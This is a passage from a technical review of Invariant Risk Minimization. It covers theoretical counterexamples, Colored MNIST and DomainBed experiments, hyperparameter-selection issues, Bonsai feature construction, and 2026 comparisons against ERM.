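Each problem had five stable and five spurious dimensions and three environments with 10,000 examples each. The researchers repeated every run 50 times. At test time they shuffled the spurious features so that relying on them no longer helped. The oracle in the table is ERM trained on data with those features already shuffled. The figures are averages over the three environments.

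| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (mean squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.42 |
| Example 1, scrambled | 13.33 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Example 2 (error rate) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Example 3 (error rate) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Example 3, scrambled | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |

With three environments, IRMv1 came near the oracle only on Example 1 and its scrambled version. Three is fewer than Theorem 9 requires, but was probably enough there because the environments differ only in a noise level. On Example 3, IRMv1 was no better than guessing with three environments but came close to the optimum with about six. That is one more than the number of spurious dimensions, which matches Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold.

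In Example 2, ERM still outperformed IRMv1 when there were more environments. The animal features completely determine the label, so the problem is realizable, and Bottou thought invariance had little to offer for such problems. The tuning protocol may have put IRMv1 at a disadvantage in general, because Aubin and colleagues chose the settings, including the penalty weight, by the error on validation data in which the spurious correlations were intact. This favors settings that lead a model to use those correlations.

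### Nonlinear models

For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the same hidden features but let the input be any one-to-one function of them. They draw balls around the training means of the unstable features, large enough to contain nearly all of the training data. They then construct a predictor that uses only the stable features inside the balls. Outside the balls, it uses all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

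With 100 unstable dimensions and one reasonable choice of radius, their bound implies that fewer than four in a million training examples fall outside the balls. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. But in a new environment whose mean is far from all the balls, nearly all the data fall outside them, where the predictor is the same as ERM. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can be around 97 percent.

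The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. Rosenfeld et al. argue that minimizing the IRM objective will often favor this predictor, because it has a lower risk outside the balls and barely increases the penalty. However, the reduction in risk is also tiny, since it comes from a few examples in a million, and a network would have to learn the boundary of the balls from those examples. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that a representation can memorize them. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for nonlinear IRM, but it does not establish the abstract's broader conclusion that IRM is fundamentally no improvement on ERM in this setting. The linear result is more damaging, because with too few environments the best solution of the IRM problem itself uses unstable features, so better optimization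 would not help.

Kamath et al. also give conditions under which a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in new ones. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, which determines the data distribution. If the distribution depends on θ continuously but not analytically, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the distribution can start to change in a new way just outside the range they cover. If the dependence is analytic, its behavior on a small interval fixes it everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are then enough to identify every invariant predictor.

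The reason is that a finite set of inputs allows only finitely many essentially different representations. For each one, the expected label given the representation is either the same for every θ or different for almost any two values of θ. This supports a guess in the 2019 paper that testing against a richer class of classifiers would require fewer environments. For the scalar test in IRMv1, Kamath and colleagues could prove the corresponding result only with a continuous range of training environments.

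Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, more directly address what training finds. They analyze the end state of training in a model where each feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters, and check the results in small neural networks. The outcome depends on how a penalty behaves when the weight on a spurious feature is close to zero. A penalty that starts with second-order terms in the parameters can remove the feature entirely at a finite strength. IRM's penalty starts at fourth order, so it shrinks the feature's weight gradually but doesn't eliminate it at any finite λ, as in the three-variable example. Higher-order terms complicate this when λ is large. In the experiments, reliance on the spurious feature did not always fall steadily as λ rose.

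### When several predictors are invariant

Even if the training environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor, IRM still has to choose one, and it chooses the one with the lowest training risk. Kamath and colleagues give an example where this choice goes wrong. The label is 1 or −1, and the inputs X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, so each input gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both.

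The environments differ in a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3, and X2 is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ. The loss, half the mean squared error, is 0.47 for the rule based on X1 and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the rule based on X2. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the rule based on X2. As θ approaches 1/3, the loss of that rule approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting zero. This is only slightly worse than the rule based on X1, but more training environments with negative θ would not remove the difference.

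This is consistent with the paper's claim about E_all, where environments that hold every input fixed leave only one invariant predictor. Kamath et al. consider a narrower family of environments, and most applications would also involve a narrower family.

A narrower family can also make the invariant rule the wrong choice. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies ERM with one stable feature and one shortcut. In one setting, the stable feature's correlation with the label is 0.55, and the shortcut's averages 0.80 in training. Given enough data, ERM predicts from the shortcut. If the shortcut's correlation drops to 0.70 in a new environment, ERM's error rate is 15 percent, compared with 22.5 percent for the stable feature. If it drops to −0.30, ERM's error rate is 65 percent. The stable feature is better only when the shortcut's correlation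 is below 0.55.

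## How well does the method work in experiments?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* contains two experiments, one with synthetic regression data and one with colored digits. The first is a larger version of the three-variable example, in which X1 and X2 have ten dimensions each and the true weights are random. Arjovsky and colleagues tried eight set-ups, which combine three choices:

- The learner receives either the variables themselves or a scrambled mixture of them.
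- A hidden variable influences X1, X2 and Y, or there is no such variable.
- The noise in Y changes between environments, or the noise in X2 does.

The experiment used three training environments, one of which also served to choose λ. IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the variables as causes, so it made small errors on X2 and large ones on X1. But only one of the eight set-ups has the kind of data ICP was designed for, with no scrambling, no hidden variable and constant noise in Y. Xiao and Madhyastha later found that IRMv1's advantage over ERM also depends on the scale of the true weights.

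### Colored MNIST

The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became the standard test of the method. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Arjovsky et al. built the data in three steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if its digit is 0–4 and 1 if it is 5–9.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Color the image red if the label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colors with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

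Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test. The table gives the best log-odds for label 1 given a red image and, separately, given a digit from 5 to 9, assuming the two labels are equally common.

| Feature | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color is red | 1.39 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
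| Digit is 5–9 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A classifier that uses only color needs a different output in each environment, so color fails the invariance test that the digit passes. Digit and color are independent given the label, so their log-odds add. When they disagree, the combined log-odds favor the label indicated by color, by 0.29 in the first training environment and 1.10 in the second. The best strategy in training is therefore to always follow the color, which gives 85 percent accuracy in training and 10 percent in the test environment.

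Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. For comparison, they trained a network with ERM on grayscale images, so that it could not use color.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

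ERM's training accuracy was above 85 percent, so the network probably memorized some of the noisy labels as well as learning the color. IRMv1 removed most of the dependence on color, but the four-point gap between its training and test accuracy suggests that some remained. When Arjovsky et al. plotted the frequency of the label 1 against the network's output, the curves for the different environments were closer together under IRMv1 than under ERM. They still diverged at extreme outputs, where there were few examples to learn from.

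The experiment shows that a network can learn to ignore color from two environments in which color is always helpful, but not that this requires IRM's form of invariance. The digits and label frequencies are the same in every environment, and Arjovsky et al. acknowledge that matching the distribution of outputs for each label could in principle work equally well.

### Choosing the settings

A network's accuracy depends on settings such as its size, its learning rate and λ. For IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks with random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues pointed out this difference and noted that it gives IRMv1 a significant advantage. A user without data from the test environment could not choose IRMv1's settings this way.

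To remove the advantage of selected settings, Kamath et al. repeated the experiment 100 times for each method with random settings from the original ranges. They used squared error and compared losses instead of accuracies. The best invariant rule has a test loss of 0.375, always predicting zero has a loss of 0.5, and the ideal ERM rule has a loss of 0.985. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM, so its advantage did not come only from the selection of settings. But the training objective did not identify the good settings. The network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training data had a test loss notably worse than 0.5.

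They also tried the version with 10 percent label noise, where their two-bit analysis predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM. With the original network, the two methods performed about the same. The predicted failure was easier to see when separate parts of the network processed shape and color, and clearest when color was the stable feature and the digit was the unstable one.

Two of IRM's authors made the choice of settings a central part of a much larger comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software testbed with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. For each dataset they held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 trained networks. They compared three rules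 for choosing among the settings:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out* trains with each training environment left out in turn, and picks the settings that do best on average in the missing one.
- *Test-domain validation*, or the oracle, picks the model that does best on held-out examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, and include it to show what better selection might achieve.

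The table separates Colored MNIST from the other six datasets, whose averages follow from the published figures for each dataset.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | Other six: ERM | Other six: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

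The Colored MNIST figures average over all three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the original 66.9 percent. When the reversed environment is in the training set, the color correlations largely cancel and ERM gains little from using color. IRM's lead of almost 12 points under the oracle disappears under training-domain validation, which favors models that use color. With only two training environments, leave-one-domain-out validation leaves a single environment to train on, so IRM has no variation to learn from.

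On the other six datasets, IRM was slightly behind ERM on average under every rule. Most of the gap comes from DomainNet, where both methods scored lowest. IRM reached 35.7 percent there and ERM 41.2 under training-domain validation. On Terra Incognita, which uses the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, IRM was 0.7 points ahead under that rule and about two points behind under the others. None of the other algorithms exceeded ERM's average over all seven datasets by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes to the training images) and careful tuning.

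IRM may have little room to improve on ERM on these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all of them except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. For example, a dog is labeled a dog in both photographs and cartoons. ERM has a good chance of succeeding on such problems, as the dialogue in the 2019 paper anticipated. The comparison is therefore better evidence about IRM's value on common image benchmarks than about its value where correlations change. However, IRM came without a rule for choosing λ, which does count against it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, regard any algorithm without such a rule as incomplete, which implies that IRM is incomplete too.

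### Why training is difficult

IRMv1 can fail even when it is tuned on test results, so poor selection is only part of the problem. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, ran nine methods for out-of-distribution generalization on Colored MNIST. They used test accuracy to choose the penalty weight and when to stop training. When the networks started from random weights, all nine methods failed at every penalty weight, and IRMv1 reached only 54.0 percent test accuracy. When they first trained the network with ERM for a while and then switched on the penalty, IRMv1 reached 68.9 percent.

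The original experiment included a mild form of this pretraining. Its code kept λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 training steps, then raised it to a value between 100 and a million. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, too much pretraining could lower a method's final accuracy by more than 20 points, and the user cannot tell from the training data when to stop pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the penalties can preserve a good solution. They trained a network to use only the digit by giving it images without color, then continued training it on the colored images with the largest penalty weight in their search. Under all six methods tested, including IRMv1, test accuracy drifted away from its starting value as the network began to use color. They offer two explanations: either the constraints have false solutions, as in the two-bit counterexample, or the penalties are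 too weak to enforce the constraints. For IRMv1, weak penalties seem more likely, since the false solutions of the two-bit problem do not exist at 25 percent label noise. This explanation would also fit the three-variable example, where every finite λ leaves some weight on the spurious feature.

So the penalty is too strong for training to find a good solution from scratch, and too weak to keep one. The remedy that Zhang et al. propose is to build a varied set of features before applying any penalty. Their algorithm, nicknamed Bonsai, has two phases:

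1. *Discovery.* Train a network in the ordinary way, then split the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Train a second network from scratch to minimize the larger of its average losses on the two groups. A network that repeats the first one's strategy does badly on the second group, so it has to find other features. Further rounds add more groups.
2. *Synthesis.* Train one new network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, using a separate linear output layer for each. Its shared layers must then contain all the features that the earlier networks found.

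IRMv1 or another method can then start from these shared layers and either adjust them or freeze them and train only the layers above them. After two rounds of discovery, the test accuracies on Colored MNIST were as follows.

| Starting point | IRMv1 (%) | ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0 | 27.3 |
| ERM pretraining | 68.9 | 27.3 |
| Bonsai features, adjustable | 66.5 | 43.4 |
| Bonsai features, frozen | 69.9 | 35.6 |
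| Network trained without color | – | 72.1 |

With frozen features, all six penalty methods reached test accuracies between 68.4 and 70.4 percent. IRMv1 did only one point better this way than with ERM pretraining, but settings were chosen by test accuracy, which helps the pretrained version most because its result depends so heavily on the number of pretraining steps. ERM stayed far below 50 percent with the same frozen features, so on this task the penalty improves accuracy substantially once the features are available.

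Zhang et al. tested whether IRMv1 succeeds on Colored MNIST merely by avoiding the strongest feature. They reversed the task so that the digit predicts the label better than the color does. The accuracy of a method designed to use the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9 percent on the original task to 51.0 percent on the reversed one. IRMv1 with frozen Bonsai features reached 80.3 percent on the reversed task, against 71.7 percent for ERM.

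The result was different on real medical images. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether the center of each image contains a tumor. Zhang and colleagues trained on three hospitals and tested on a fourth. They chose settings using either held-out images from the training hospitals or images from the fifth.

With settings chosen on the training hospitals, ERM reached 66.6 percent accuracy and IRMv1 after ERM pretraining reached 68.6 percent. The standard deviations over five runs were 9.8 and 6.8 points, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. With frozen Bonsai features, accuracy rose to 78.2 percent for ERM and 78.0 percent for IRMv1. Choosing settings on the fifth hospital instead gave 78.6 percent for ERM and 79.1 percent for IRMv1. Here the whole gain came from the features, and the invariance penalty added nothing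 measurable. A third round of feature discovery lowered both methods to about 73 percent when settings were chosen on the training hospitals.

The "thorny problem" note on Bottou's website, last modified in April 2022, links to the linear unit tests. Arjovsky and colleagues add there that "it is too early to give up" and link to the Bonsai paper. In his 2026 essay on invariance and truth, discussed in the previous section, Lopez-Paz defends the general idea but not this particular penalty.

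### Comparisons from 2026

Recent studies mostly use IRM as a baseline for newer methods, so researchers have little reason to get the best out of it. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compared it with ERM using a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They tried 20 random settings per method and averaged over three runs. Besides Colored MNIST, they used Waterbirds, which places land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match, and Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dogs. In the easy version, each breed mostly appears with one background in training. In the hard version, each breed appears with two, and the pairings change in the test.

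| Dataset | ERM: average (%) | IRM: average (%) | ERM: worst group (%) | IRM: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 | 65.1 | 25.1 | 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 89.2 | 23.7 | 84.4 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 | 64.7 | 54.9 | 35.2 |

A group is one combination of label and color or background, such as water birds on land. Much of IRM's improvement over ERM on Waterbirds seems to have come from how the training data were sampled. ERM sampled training examples at random, while IRM sampled equally from each environment. Four other methods that sampled as IRM did, but used quite different penalties, all had worst-group accuracies between 84 and 86 percent on Waterbirds. Sampling cannot fully explain the Colored MNIST result, since one of those four methods reached only 21 percent in the worst group there. On the hard version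 of Spawrious, IRM had the lowest accuracy of all the baselines, 13 points below ERM on average. Medina and colleagues do not investigate why.

IRM has also been applied to language models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small and by now old open-weight model, on worked solutions from a larger model. They wanted it to solve problems with familiar logic in unfamiliar subject matter. Their own method uses sets of problems with the same logical structure in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and weakens updates that conflict across the four subjects. The table gives accuracy on out-of-distribution problems from three of their four benchmarks. The last row is a version of their method that trains on all four subjects but averages the updates, with no mechanism for invariance.

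| Method | ARB (%) | LogiQA 2.0 (%) | ReClor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| Four subjects, plain averaging | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |

On the fourth benchmark, a transfer test based on mathematics problems, IRM beat ERM by 2.4 points. The gains are consistent across the benchmarks and larger than the variation between runs. But IRM also improved accuracy on familiar problems, by 1.5 to 2.1 points, so part of the gain is probably a general improvement and not better transfer. IRM took 3.8 hours per pass through the data instead of 2.3. Cheng and colleagues also found that the penalty is sensitive to the learning rate.

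Plain averaging over the four subjects scored about six points higher than IRM on each of the three benchmarks. If IRM had the same training data, the penalty made the model worse. If IRM had less varied data, the extra variety helped more than the penalty did.
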